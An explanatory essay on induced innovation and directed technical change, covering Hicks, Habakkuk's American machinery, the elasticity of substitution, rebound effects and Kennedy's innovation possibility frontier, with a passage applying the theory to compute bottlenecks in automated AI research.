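# Induced innovation and directed technical change: does scarcity of an input lead to inventions that save it?

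## Scarce inputs, prices and the direction of invention

Induced innovation is invention whose direction responds to the prices or scarcity of inputs to production. If wages rise relative to the cost of machinery, inventors should put more effort into saving labour. The British economist John Hicks gave the idea its standard form in 1932. Economic historians have since used it to explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain, and other economists have tested it on farming and energy-saving equipment. Since the late 1990s, Daron Acemoglu and others have recast it as directed technical change, a family of models in which profit-seeking inventors choose which input to make more productive.

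Hicks first stated the idea of induced innovation in one sentence of *The Theory of Wages* (1932). He wrote that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", namely invention that saves on the input that has become relatively expensive.

That sentence makes two separate claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that inventors turn towards saving the input that has become more expensive, and the second is that the price change increases the total amount of invention. Evan and Holý (2020), in *Economic Conditions for Innovation*, point out that inventive activity in the 1970s fell from its 1960s level even though wages and energy prices both rose. This counts against the claim about amount, but it is little evidence on whether the remaining inventors changed direction. Scarcity of an input may also discourage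 invention. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, observes that when labour is scarce and expensive, there are fewer workers to use a new technology and the firms that might buy it make lower profits.

Hicks wanted to explain why the great majority of inventions seemed to him to save labour, while he struggled to name clear cases that saved capital (wireless was the stock example). He preferred the explanation that capital in Europe had grown faster than the labour force for centuries, which made labour relatively expensive and encouraged inventions that saved it. He also considered two explanations that did not satisfy him. Labour-saving inventions may attract more notice because they cause more social friction, or the mechanical sciences may simply have happened to favour machines. He allowed that many inventions, which he called "autonomous", owe nothing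 to prices, and he assumed, for want of better knowledge, that these divide evenly between saving labour and saving capital. Because Hicks counted no inventions and only assumed the even division, his argument shows only that the pattern is consistent with his hypothesis.

### Habakkuk's American machines

The best-known historical illustration, retold by James and Skinner (1984) in *The Resolution of the Labor Scarcity Paradox*, comes from the United States. At the 1851 Crystal Palace Exhibition in London, American machinery surprised a British public that thought of America as primitive. Two years later, English commissioners went to report on an exhibition in New York, but its opening was delayed, so they toured American factories instead. One of them, the machine-tool maker Joseph Whitworth, reported that Americans applied machinery wherever they could, and he attributed this to scarce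 and costly labour.

The historian H. J. Habakkuk turned the observation into a general claim in 1962, following an earlier article by Erwin Rothbarth. Land in America was plentiful, so workers could earn well by farming, and manufacturers had to match those earnings. High wages gave American manufacturers a stronger reason to mechanise than their British rivals had, and Habakkuk thought they also made American technical progress faster.

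Historians have argued for decades over the claim that scarcity of an input leads to inventions that save it, even though the claim seems almost obvious. Understanding their disagreement requires a few terms from the theory of production.

### Marginal product, cost share and the elasticity of substitution

An input is anything a producer uses to make output, such as labour, land, energy or computing power. Its marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other inputs and the technology unchanged. In a workshop with ten looms, an eleventh weaver adds some cloth, but probably less than the tenth did. Competitive firms pay roughly the value of what the last unit of an input adds for each unit they use. A scarce input therefore tends to be expensive, and economists use the two words interchangeably. An input's cost share is the fraction of total cost spent on it.

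The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which firms use two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by 1 per cent. For example, if wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the rental price of machines, σ is about 0.5 if firms use about 5 per cent more machines per worker, and about 2 if they use about 20 per cent more. Two inputs are gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1.

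The dividing line is 1 because of how cost shares respond to prices. When σ is below 1 and an input's relative price rises, firms reduce their relative use of it proportionally less than the price increase, so it takes a larger share of their spending. Hicks introduced σ in the same book for this purpose and applied it to British figures. Property's share of home-produced income fell from about 34 per cent in 1880 to about 31 per cent in 1913. If capital was growing faster than labour over those years, as he supposed, σ must have been somewhat below 1.

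Most of the modern literature works with a formula in which σ is constant, the CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"). Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced it in 1961, in a paper whose history Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, reconstructs from archives. For two inputs K and L it reads

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

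where Y is output and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The exponent ρ is negative for complements and positive for substitutes. At σ = 1 it is zero and the formula breaks down, but as σ approaches 1 the formula approaches a simpler one, $Y = K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$, which economists call Cobb–Douglas.

Now hold K at 1, give both inputs equal weight, and let L grow.

| σ | Output at L = 1 | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 | Ceiling | Cost share of K at L = 100 |
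|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 | 99% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 | 76% |
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | none | 9% |

The top row is easy to check by hand. With σ = 0.5, the exponent ρ is −1, so output is 1 divided by (0.5 + 0.5/L). As L grows, 0.5/L approaches zero and output approaches 1/0.5, which is 2, but never exceeds it. K has become a bottleneck, an input whose fixed quantity limits output however much of the other inputs one adds.

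When σ is 0.8, output still has a ceiling, but a much higher one, and a thousandfold increase in L raises output only about halfway to it. At σ = 1 the ceiling disappears, though each tenfold increase in L only roughly triples output. When σ is above 1, L can eventually produce nearly all the output, and the fixed input hardly matters.

If firms pay inputs their marginal products, a hundredfold rise in L raises the price of K relative to L 10,000-fold when σ is 0.5, but only tenfold when σ is 2. So the price change that is supposed to spur invention is largest when K and L are hardest to substitute for each other.

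The table holds technology constant. An invention that lets one unit of K do the work of two would raise the ceiling in the top row from 2 to 4, and another such invention would raise it to 8. Scarcity might well steer inventors towards the scarce input but still produce too few inventions, too slowly, to stop that input from limiting output.

### Switching, adopting and inventing

When an input becomes more expensive, a firm can use less of it in several ways. It can switch to another method it already knows, such as giving each worker more looms of the same type when wages rise. It can adopt an existing invention that was unprofitable at the old prices. Or it can look for a method that nobody has yet devised, and only this search is induced innovation.

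The spinning jenny shows how easily evidence about adoption can be confused with evidence about invention. Acemoglu reports the economic historian Robert Allen's argument that high wages in eighteenth-century Britain explain both why the jenny was invented there and why it spread rapidly, while France and India, where labour was cheaper, adopted it slowly. The slow uptake abroad is evidence about adoption, because the machine already existed and wages determined whether it was worth buying. Only the jenny's British origin is evidence about invention, and one case is weak support for a general rule.

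Hicks defined substitution a little differently, as any move away from the expensive input. This included consumers' shifts towards goods that need less of it, and the search for new methods. An invention that would not have been profitable at the old prices makes adjustment easier, which means it raises σ. Hicks also allowed for inventions that would have been profitable at the old prices but were found only because a price change prompted someone to look. He thought these were uncommon, and the only ones likely to lower real wages. Without any invention, he argued, σ would fall as capital accumulated and the best uses of known methods ran out. Invention could offset the fall, conceivably for ever, but doing so would get harder as the process went on.

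The boundary between substitution and invention is blurred in practice. Textbooks draw a smooth curve of all the known ways to make a given output, and treat substitution as a free, instant move along the curve and invention as a shift of the curve. According to Thirtle and Ruttan's survey, *The Role of Demand and Supply in the Generation and Diffusion* (1986), the economist Nathan Rosenberg thought the curve was largely a fiction. Knowledge of production methods is costly, so a country with expensive labour has little reason to keep detailed knowledge of labour-intensive methods it never uses. If a firm has to pay for research before it can switch methods, the switch is already partly invention, and the methods available today came from earlier research.

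The distinction between switching to a known method and inventing a new one is still useful, even though the textbook picture of it is open to fair objection. When wages rise, firms would be expected to use more machines per worker even if nobody invented anything. An increase in machines per worker is therefore not evidence of induced innovation unless something else, such as patents or the date of a new design, shows that the method was new.

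Habakkuk's claim has this difficulty. The economic historian Peter Temin complained in the 1960s that neither Rothbarth nor Habakkuk had clearly separated having more machinery per worker from having better machinery. Another historian, S. B. Saul, called for an equally careful distinction between invention and diffusion. Thirtle and Ruttan explain that the best methods could have been the same in the two countries, with American factories adopting them sooner.

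Temin also objected more directly that American interest rates were higher than British ones, whereas in his model plentiful land makes labour scarce in manufacturing only if they are lower. Labour may have been expensive in America, but capital was even more expensive. Alexander Field later found that American manufacturing as a whole used much less capital per worker than British manufacturing.

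James and Skinner reconcile this with the engineers' reports by noting that only a few trades had impressed the engineers. These were guns, clocks, furniture, hardware, farm implements and some others, which together made up 7 per cent of American manufacturing output in 1849. These trades relied on skilled workers, who earned $329 a year against an average of $237 in the rest of manufacturing. Their machinery worked well with cheap natural resources and could replace skilled workers, so mechanising was profitable even at high interest rates, which was not the case in other trades.

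Their model gives both countries the same range of techniques and sets aside the question of better machines, yet substitution alone reproduces the pattern the engineers described. The use of machines in the most famous case of induced innovation can therefore be explained without innovation. Whether expensive labour also led American inventors to design different machines remains open. On the British side, Evan and Holý note that the Netherlands industrialised much later than Britain despite having higher incomes. They conclude that expensive labour had to be combined with another input that was cheap, which in Britain was coal.

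### Abundant researchers and fixed computing power

Forecasters of AI progress have recently considered the case in which one input grows rapidly while the other stays fixed. AI research uses cognitive labour (the thinking that people or AI systems do) and research compute (the computing power that a developer uses for experiments). If an AI system can do the work of a human AI researcher, better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of it, so cognitive labour can multiply while the number of chips stays the same. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) holds physical compute fixed because new hardware is unlikely to be part of the feedback loop over the short periods in question.

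Whitfill and Wu (2025) explain in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if the two inputs are gross complements, the speed-up fades as research compute becomes the bottleneck. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, uses the CES formula to estimate roughly how much AI software progress could speed up. Estimates from other parts of the economy, which correspond to σ between about 0.45 and 0.87, would cap it at between 2 and 100 times its present pace. Such estimates tend to come from settings where the ratio of the two inputs varied only about twofold, so they are a poor basis for predicting what happens when one input grows a thousandfold.

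These ceilings, like those in the table, assume that research methods stay fixed. A large supply of automated researchers would make compute the expensive input. According to Hicks's proposition, the researchers would then try to invent ways to use less of it, such as learning from smaller experiments or stopping unpromising ones early. Do the formal models predict this shift? If it happened, would compute-saving methods arrive fast enough to keep raising the ceiling?

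## Three meanings of "saving" an input

Economists use "saving" for three different effects. A compute-saving method could let one chip do the work of two. It could lead AI developers to use fewer chips per researcher even if prices stayed the same. Or it could make an extra chip worth less than before. These effects don't always occur together, since an invention can let each chip do more work and still leave developers wanting more chips.

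More precise terms help distinguish the effects. Suppose output Y depends on two inputs, K and L, and on the level A of some technology, so that Y = F(K, L, A), and output rises with A. MP denotes an input's marginal product.

| Term | Effect of a rise in A | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| K-augmenting | It acts like having more K | $Y = F(AK, L)$ |
| Biased toward K | K's marginal product rises relative to L's, at given quantities | $\partial(MP_K/MP_L)/\partial A > 0$ |
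| K-saving | Firms want less K per unit of L, at given prices | $\partial(K/L)/\partial A < 0$ |
| Strongly K-saving | K's marginal product falls in absolute terms, at given quantities | $\partial MP_K/\partial A < 0$ |

With two inputs, a K-saving technology is the same as one biased toward L. If K's marginal product falls relative to L's while prices stay the same, firms cut back on K until relative marginal products match relative prices again. Augmentation describes only what the technology does to the input and doesn't determine which input firms will then want more of.

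The last term comes from Acemoglu, who added "strongly" because other economists had used "labour-saving" in several senses. He proves that scarce labour speeds up invention when technology is strongly labour-saving. Usage still varies. Känzig and Williamson, in *Unraveling the drivers of energy-saving technical change*, call a technology "energy-saving" when it multiplies the effective quantity of energy, which is energy-augmenting in the table's terms.

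### When augmenting an input reduces demand for it

The CES production function shows how augmentation and bias are related. Give each input its own technology term, with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ as before:

$$Y = \left[\alpha (A_K K)^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)(A_L L)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Differentiating with respect to each input gives the marginal products:

$$MP_K = \alpha A_K^{\rho} K^{\rho-1} Y^{1-\rho}, \qquad MP_L = (1-\alpha) A_L^{\rho} L^{\rho-1} Y^{1-\rho}$$

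Dividing one by the other cancels the Y terms. Since ρ − 1 equals −1/σ, the result is the ratio that Acemoglu (2016), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, uses in his MIT lectures:

$$\frac{MP_K}{MP_L} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{A_K}{A_L}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{-\frac{1}{\sigma}}$$

The exponent on K/L is always negative, so more K always lowers the marginal product of K relative to that of L. The exponent on the technology terms changes sign at σ = 1. Raising A_K favours K when σ is above 1 and L when σ is below 1, so a K-augmenting technology is K-saving when σ is below 1. When σ equals 1, the technology terms drop out and raising A_K does not change the relative marginal product.

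For a numerical case, set K, L and both technology terms to 1, give the inputs equal weight, and then double A_K.

| | Before | After, σ = 0.5 | After, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| Marginal product of K | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Marginal product of L | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Ratio, K to L | 1 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| Cost share of K | 50% | 33% | 59% |

The same doubling of K's effectiveness halves its relative marginal product in one case and raises it by 41 per cent in the other.

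The result for σ = 0.5 is easiest to understand in the extreme case where the inputs cannot replace each other at all. Suppose a mill has ten looms and ten weavers, and each loom needs one weaver. A new design then lets each loom do the work of two, but each now needs two weavers. Five looms occupy all ten weavers, and the other five stand idle. An eleventh loom would be worth nothing, while another weaver would be worth a good deal. Real inputs are rarely this rigid, but a milder version of this effect occurs whenever σ is below 1.

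Skilled and unskilled workers are an example of the opposite case. According to a later version of the lectures (Acemoglu 2024), most estimates put σ between them at 1.4 to 2. A technology that makes each skilled worker more effective should therefore widen the pay gap if the numbers of both kinds of worker stay the same.

In the σ = 0.5 column, K's marginal product also falls in absolute terms, from 0.50 to 0.44, so the technology is strongly K-saving. With constant returns to scale (doubling both inputs doubles output), Acemoglu's condition for this is that K's share of costs is below 1 − σ, which is stricter than σ being below 1. When K's share is larger than that, making K more effective raises output so much that even K's own marginal product rises.

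One such case is the earlier bottleneck example with σ at 0.5, K at 1 and L at 100, where K's cost share was 99 per cent. Doubling A_K raises output from 1.98 to 3.92. The marginal product of K nearly doubles and that of L roughly quadruples, so the technology is K-saving even though it makes an extra unit of K more valuable. If research compute were a bottleneck of this kind, a method that let each chip do twice as much work would make developers more eager to buy chips.

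### Efficient engines and the rebound effect

A more efficient engine augments fuel, since each litre does more work. Its owner needs less fuel for the same work, but that work also becomes cheaper, so the owner may want more of it, and other firms may buy engines for jobs they used to do by hand. Total fuel use falls unless this extra work takes at least as much fuel as the efficiency gain saves. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner give the example of someone who buys a more fuel-efficient car and then drives more.

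Economists call the lost saving the rebound effect. Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, defines it as

$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{actual energy saving}}{\text{potential energy saving}}$$

where the potential saving is what the efficiency gain would save if it went entirely into lower energy use. A rebound above 100 per cent, known as backfire, means that energy use goes up. William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that better efficiency has this effect.

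With a CES production function, a fixed energy price and fixed amounts of the other inputs, rebound is σ/(1 − S), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between energy and the other inputs and S is energy's share of costs. If σ is 0.7 and energy makes up 10 per cent of costs, rebound is about 78 per cent, so a 1 per cent gain in efficiency cuts energy use by only about 0.22 per cent. Letting capital grow in response raises rebound to about 83 per cent in Stern's example.

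Under the formula, backfire occurs when S is greater than 1 − σ, the same threshold as for strongly input-saving technology. The thresholds match because, at a fixed fuel price, firms burn less fuel only if the better engine lowers the marginal product of fuel at the quantity they were already burning. So an engine can be fuel-saving in the relative sense, using less fuel per worker or per machine at given prices, while total fuel use rises because output has grown.

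Jevons's own argument relied on changes in prices that the formula holds fixed. Lemoine (2018), in *General Equilibrium Rebound from Energy Efficiency Innovation*, quotes Jevons's example of a blast furnace that needs less coal. Profits rise and attract new capital, the price of pig iron falls, people buy more of it, and eventually there are so many more furnaces that together they burn more coal than before. Lemoine's model lets all prices adjust, and some of the adjustments reduce rebound. In particular, producing energy takes energy, so when other industries use less, the energy industry does too.

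Estimates of the total effect vary widely. Lemoine calculates a rebound of 28 per cent for an efficiency gain across all US industries other than energy supply, although gains in electronics, metals and some kinds of transport could backfire. Stern points to two studies with more empirical grounding that put economy-wide rebound at around 100 per cent. He also notes that many products on sale in developing countries today are far more efficient than those that rich countries had at the same income level, yet these economies use about as much energy per unit of output as the rich countries did then. Other things also changed, including where heavy industry is located, so the comparison cannot show that efficiency caused the extra use. Gillingham and colleagues find little support for backfire in existing research. Rebound probably cancels a substantial part of the savings, but nobody has established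 how much.

### Why prices and quantities are not enough

All these results depend on σ, and σ is hard to measure because technology changes at the same time as prices do. Suppose that over some decades wages double relative to the rental price of machines, and firms end up with twice as many machines per worker. Let K be machines, with rental price r, and L be workers, with wage w. Setting the ratio of marginal products equal to the ratio of prices and rearranging gives

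$$\frac{K}{L} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{\sigma}\left(\frac{A_K}{A_L}\right)^{\sigma-1}\left(\frac{w}{r}\right)^{\sigma}$$

The last factor is substitution in response to the price change. Any remainder must come from technology, and its size depends on σ.

| Assumed σ | Change in machines per worker from prices alone | Change left to technology | Implied technology |
|---|---|---|---|
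| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 1.41 | labour-saving |
| 1 | × 2 | none | unbiased |
| 2 | × 4 | × 0.5 | machine-saving |

Each row fits the data perfectly. An economist who assumed σ was 0.5 would count these decades as support for Hicks, since labour became expensive and technology then saved it, but one who assumed σ was 2 would conclude that technology had moved in the opposite direction to Hicks's prediction.

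Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978), in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, proved that the problem is general. Without some prior assumption about how technology changes, a complete record of one economy's output, inputs and prices is compatible with any elasticity of substitution, given a suitable bias. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, compare this with the textbook problem of estimating a demand curve, whose slope can't be inferred from a series of prices and quantities alone because the curve may have been moving.

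One common response is to assume that the bias of technology follows a steady trend. Studies that do this typically find that capital and labour are complements. Grossman and Oberfield object that this assumes the problem away, since nobody can test the assumption without already knowing σ. The trend may also absorb the long-run movements in the data, in which case the estimate captures only how firms respond to brief price changes.

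A more elaborate approach is to estimate the CES function jointly with the equations for input demand. McAdam, Willman and Leon-Ledesma, in *Identifying the elasticity of substitution with biased technical change*, used simulated data to find conditions under which this recovers both σ and the bias. But Stewart and Li, in *Are factor biases and substitution identifiable?*, applied the method to real Canadian data for 1961 to 2012 and could not separate substitution from bias. They found several quite different sets of parameters that each gave a locally best fit.

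The more convincing solution is to use price changes unrelated to the bias of technology, which Oberfield and Raval say is required to identify σ. Devesh Raval, for example, used shifts in the local supply of labour to American factories and found a σ between capital and labour of 0.3 to 0.5 within a plant. Grossman and Oberfield report that the figure for US manufacturing as a whole is mostly between 0.5 and 0.7. It is higher because a wage rise also makes plants that rely on machines grow relative to plants that rely on workers.

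Känzig and Williamson did something similar for energy, using disruptions to the oil supply. New technology takes years to develop, so energy technology is unlikely to change in the same quarter as a sudden disruption. They estimated σ between energy and other inputs at 0.026, which is close to no substitution.

### Working backwards from an assumed elasticity

Once a researcher has settled on a value of σ, the technology series follows by arithmetic. In the CES function, energy's cost share S depends on σ, on output Y, on energy use E and on the energy-augmenting term A_E. Taking growth rates and solving for the technology term gives, in Känzig and Williamson's method,

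$$\Delta \ln A_E = \Delta \ln\frac{Y}{E} + \frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}\,\Delta \ln S$$

Δ ln stands for a growth rate. Every quantity on the right except σ comes from published statistics. The equation has no solution at σ = 1, where the cost share is constant and carries no information about technology.

Suppose output per unit of energy grows by 2 per cent in a year when higher prices raise energy's share of costs by 5 per cent. The implied improvement in energy-augmenting technology is about 2.1 per cent if σ is 0.026, 7 per cent if σ is 0.5, and 22 per cent if σ is 0.8. If σ is 2, the technology got worse by 8 per cent. The choice of σ matters most in years when prices move sharply, which are also the best years for testing induced innovation.

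Känzig and Williamson calculate their series, which accelerates after the oil shocks of the 1970s, using their quarterly σ of 0.026 for the whole period since 1949. Firms can do little about an oil price rise within a quarter, but over ten years they can insulate buildings and replace old boilers with efficient models that were already on the market. Earlier studies found much more substitution over longer periods. Because σ is fixed near zero, the method counts nearly all of that slow switching as new technology.

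## Early theory: the innovation possibility frontier and its critics

Hicks never explained why a profit-seeking firm should care which input an invention saves, an objection the economist W. E. G. Salter pressed in 1960. A competitive firm pays each input its marginal product, so a dollar spent on labour buys as much extra output as a dollar spent on machines, and neither input is more expensive for what it produces. When wages rise, the firm welcomes any invention that lowers its total cost, whether it saves labour or capital.

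Thirtle and Ruttan consider the dispute largely semantic. Salter counted every design engineers could develop from existing science as an already available method, so developing a new design was substitution by definition. But his point about motive does not depend on that definition, and other economists had to answer it.

In *Does the Market Direct the Relative Factor-Saving Effects of Technological Progress?*, Fellner (1962) agreed with Salter that a firm has no reason to prefer labour-saving to capital-saving inventions if both are equally easy to find and it can hire all the labour and capital it wants at going prices. He then described two situations in which a firm would have reason to prefer one kind.

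One is a change in prices after the invention. Suppose a product takes $50 of labour and $50 of capital. One invention would cut the labour needed by a fifth and another would cut the capital by a fifth, so either would lower the cost to $90. If wages then rise by 20 per cent, the product costs $98 with the first invention and $100 with the second. A firm that expects the rise should look for the first. In 1962 Fellner treated this as a qualification, and he had in mind methods already discovered but left unused, which is closer to adoption than to invention. Thirtle and Ruttan report that across his studies he went further and argued that an expected shortage is enough to bias invention.

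In the other situation, which Fellner stressed more in 1962, a firm's own hiring pushes up the price it pays. In a tight labour market even a fairly small employer may have to lure workers from its rivals, so each extra worker costs more than the going wage. He thought this mechanism had probably kept invention from becoming too labour-saving or too capital-saving, but he knew of no observations that would justify a much stronger claim.

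Ahmad answered in 1966 without assuming foresight or imperfect markets. In his model, a firm with a given research budget could develop any one of many processes. Suppose there are three, which make a unit of output with 10 units of labour and 40 of capital, 20 of each, or 40 of labour and 10 of capital. If both inputs cost $1 a unit, the second process is cheapest, at $40. If the wage triples, the first is cheapest, at $70, compared with $80 for the second and $130 for the third. Although the firm cares only about total cost, as Salter said, it now develops the process that uses less labour.

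Ahmad called the outer edge of all such candidates the innovation possibility curve. Hayami and Ruttan later built their account of farming on it. Binswanger (1972), in *Induced Innovation*, points out that the theory matters only if the undeveloped processes differ from one another much more than a firm can vary its existing process. Otherwise ordinary substitution would have nearly the same effect. Ahmad also recognised that the curve might move unevenly as science advances, making labour-saving processes easier to find whatever the wage. Because he held the amount of research constant, his model covers only the direction of innovation.

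### Kennedy's frontier

In Charles Kennedy's 1964 model, firms choose how fast to improve each input based on how much they already spend on it. The model does not require a change in prices.

Let $g_K$ and $g_L$ be the yearly growth rates of the technology terms $A_K$ and $A_L$ for capital and labour. Kennedy assumed that faster growth in one means slower growth in the other, along a fixed curve $g_L = f(g_K)$ called the innovation possibility frontier. The curve bends outwards, so each additional percentage point of $g_K$ lowers $g_L$ by more than the last.

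If labour makes up 60 per cent of costs, a 1 per cent rise in $A_L$ saves about 0.6 per cent of total cost, while a 1 per cent rise in $A_K$ saves only about 0.4 per cent. With $s_K$ and $s_L = 1 - s_K$ as the cost shares, and with input prices given, unit cost falls at the rate

$$s_K\, g_K + (1-s_K)\, f(g_K)$$

Kennedy's firms choose $g_K$ to make this as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

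$$-f'(g_K) = \frac{s_K}{1-s_K}$$

The left side is how much labour augmentation a firm gives up for one more point of capital augmentation. The right side is how much that point is worth relative to a point of labour augmentation.

A convenient frontier is the quarter circle $g_K^2 + g_L^2 = 13$, with both rates in per cent per year. Its slope is $-g_K/g_L$, so the condition becomes $g_K/g_L = s_K/s_L$, and firms improve each input at a rate proportional to what they spend on it.

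| Labour's cost share | Growth of $A_L$ | Growth of $A_K$ | Fall in unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.55% | 2.55% | 2.55% |
| 60% | 3.00% | 2.00% | 2.60% |
| 80% | 3.50% | 0.87% | 2.97% |

So "expensive" here means taking a large share of costs, which is not what Hicks meant. Stiglitz (2006), in *Samuelson and the Factor Bias of Technological Change*, objects to the older literature that labour can't be in short supply in standard theory, because supply equals demand, and that calling wages "high" means little when productivity is high too. Using the cost share avoids this difficulty because it measures what firms pay for labour relative to what they produce.

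Hicks's prediction about the direction of invention still holds in Kennedy's model, though the mechanism depends on σ. When labour becomes scarcer relative to capital, its cost share rises if σ is below 1, and firms shift towards augmenting labour. If σ is above 1, labour's share falls and firms shift towards augmenting capital. Both shifts save labour, so they lower the relative demand for it.

### Where the cost shares settle

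The choice of technology in turn changes the cost shares. Multiplying the ratio of marginal products for the CES function by K/L gives

$$\frac{s_K}{s_L} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{A_K K}{A_L L}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

Unless σ is exactly 1, the shares are constant only when effective capital, $A_K K$, and effective labour, $A_L L$, grow at the same rate. If capital grows 1 percentage point a year faster than labour, $A_L must grow 1 point faster than $A_K$. On the quarter circle, this happens when $A_L$ grows at 3 per cent and $A_K$ at 2 per cent, which firms choose only when labour's share is 60 per cent. The resting point therefore depends only on the frontier and the growth of the inputs, not on the weight α.

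If the economy starts with labour's share at 65 per cent, firms put more effort into raising $A_L$, choosing growth of about 3.2 per cent for $A_L$ and 1.7 per cent for $A_K$. Effective labour then grows almost half a point a year faster than effective capital. If σ is below 1, the exponent in the formula is negative, so the input that grows faster in effective terms loses share, and labour's share falls back towards 60 per cent. If σ is above 1, labour's share rises, firms put still more effort into raising $A_L$, and the share keeps rising until labour takes nearly all the income. With σ above 1 and a starting share of 55 per cent, labour's share would fall towards zero.

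Even when the resting point is stable, the economy may take a long time to return to it. With σ at 0.5, closing half the gap between 65 and 60 per cent takes about 30 years, and with σ at 0.8 it takes about 120 years. These figures are only illustrative, because I chose the frontier for easy arithmetic.

The frontier also limits how much scarcity invention can offset. On the quarter circle, $A_L$ can never grow faster than about 3.6 per cent a year. If capital grows by 10 per cent a year, labour does not grow and σ is below 1, effective labour falls ever further behind capital. Firms end up augmenting almost nothing but labour, and output growth slows towards 3.6 per cent. Labour still limits growth, though output no longer faces the fixed ceiling that a constant technology would impose.

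*A Theory of Induced Innovation along Kennedy-Weisäcker Lines* (Samuelson, 1965) and *A Model of Induced Invention, Growth and Distribution* (Drandakis and Phelps, 1966) later put Kennedy's frontier into the standard theory of economic growth. Kennedy disapproved of Samuelson's version. According to *Neutral Technical Progress and the Measure of Value* (Nukulkit, 2018), Kennedy had hoped the frontier would "swallow up the traditional production function and replace it altogether".

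In the version by Drandakis and Phelps, people save and invest a constant fraction of output, so capital grows with the economy. Acemoglu (2001), in *Factor Prices and Technical Change*, explains that society can obtain more of the services of capital either by building machines or by improving them, but with a fixed workforce it can obtain more effective labour only through better technology. On a path where output and capital grow at the same steady rate, all technical change therefore augments labour, and $g_K$ is zero. The cost shares are constant at whatever values match the slope of the frontier at that point. The model thus derives purely labour-augmenting technical change, which growth theorists had previously had to assume.

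Drandakis and Phelps showed that the economy approaches this path if σ is below 1. Stiglitz's *Unemployment and Innovation* (2014) adds that the economy oscillates around the path as it approaches. It also finds that there can be several steady states if σ is below 1 at high and low ratios of effective capital to labour but above 1 in between.

### What the frontier leaves unexplained

In Kennedy's model, firms get their inventions free. Solow (1967), in *Some Recent Developments in the Theory of Production*, noted that the theory did not account for the resources used in research. William Nordhaus gave the fullest critique in 1973. According to Thirtle and Ruttan, he objected that Kennedy had replaced unexplained technical change with an unexplained frontier. In earlier work, Nordhaus had remarked that competition survives in such a model more or less only if "a new book of blueprints falls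 from the sky every period".

It is hard to include the cost of research in a model of competitive firms. With constant returns to scale, a competitive firm that pays each input its marginal product has no revenue left to pay researchers. If the firm also chooses its technology, returns are increasing, since doubling K, L, $A_K$ and $A_L$ together quadruples output. Acemoglu points out that a profit-maximising firm facing given prices then has no well-defined best plan. In the models of the 1960s, firms therefore maximise the immediate rate of cost reduction instead of profit. The philosopher Jon Elster complained that Kennedy's theory had maximisation without a maximiser, because it does not explain how a firm finds the frontier or moves along it.

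Kennedy's frontier also takes no account of past choices. It offers the same options after a century of labour augmentation as at the start, although the easiest improvements might have run out by then. Nordhaus tried a version in which further gains become harder as each technology term nears a limit, and scientific progress moves the limits. Steady growth with constant shares was then possible only if science happened to move the limits in a purely labour-augmenting direction. Thirtle and Ruttan observe that this seems equivalent to the assumption that Kennedy's theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

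The lack of any explanation for the frontier's shape is, if anything, more damaging, because the shape determines the results. In the model of Drandakis and Phelps, a frontier with a slope of −1/2 where $g_K$ is zero gives labour two-thirds of income in the long run. The quarter circle is flat there, so labour's share would approach 100 per cent. Ahmad objected that one could just as well draw the frontier in amounts of each input saved per unit of output instead of percentage rates. Input prices rather than cost shares would then decide the direction of invention. Solow reports a related worry of Samuelson's, that an input which makes up most of a firm's costs may offer more places to look for savings. In that case the frontier itself would depend on cost shares, and in at least one version the tendency towards labour augmentation disappears.

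Later models dealt best with the cost of research. Kamien and Schwartz (1968), in *Optimal "Induced" Technical Change*, modelled a profit-maximising firm with a fixed research budget. They found that the firm's choice of technical change depends on its initial technology, relative input prices and the cost of acquiring each type of change. Binswanger later let the budget vary. In his model, as Thirtle and Ruttan summarise it, firms do more research on saving an input when the present value of their expected spending on it rises. This quantity combines Hicks's prices, Fellner's expectations and Kennedy's cost shares. A higher value of output, by contrast, raises the whole research budget, so the model separates the direction of invention from its amount.

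Acemoglu's own models resolve the conflict with competition by having firms with market power develop technology and sell it for profit. Economists also made some progress in accounting for past choices. Thirtle and Ruttan describe a model by Wesley Magat in which the possibilities for saving each input run out at a separate rate, and Stiglitz notes that a firm's choice today changes its later options.

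None of these models derives the frontier's shape from how research works. Binswanger compares the problem to growing bananas in Quebec, which is possible in heated greenhouses but too expensive to do commercially. If saving one input is that much harder than saving another, invention will hardly respond to prices, however strong the incentive. Researchers need evidence on each input to know how hard it is to save.

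## Acemoglu's model of directed technical change

In Acemoglu's models, inventors recover the cost of research by selling patented machines for more than they cost to make, so the direction of invention depends on which machines earn more profit. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu 2002) identifies two effects on that profit, one favouring inventions for the scarce input and the other favouring inventions for the abundant one.

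### Two goods and their machines

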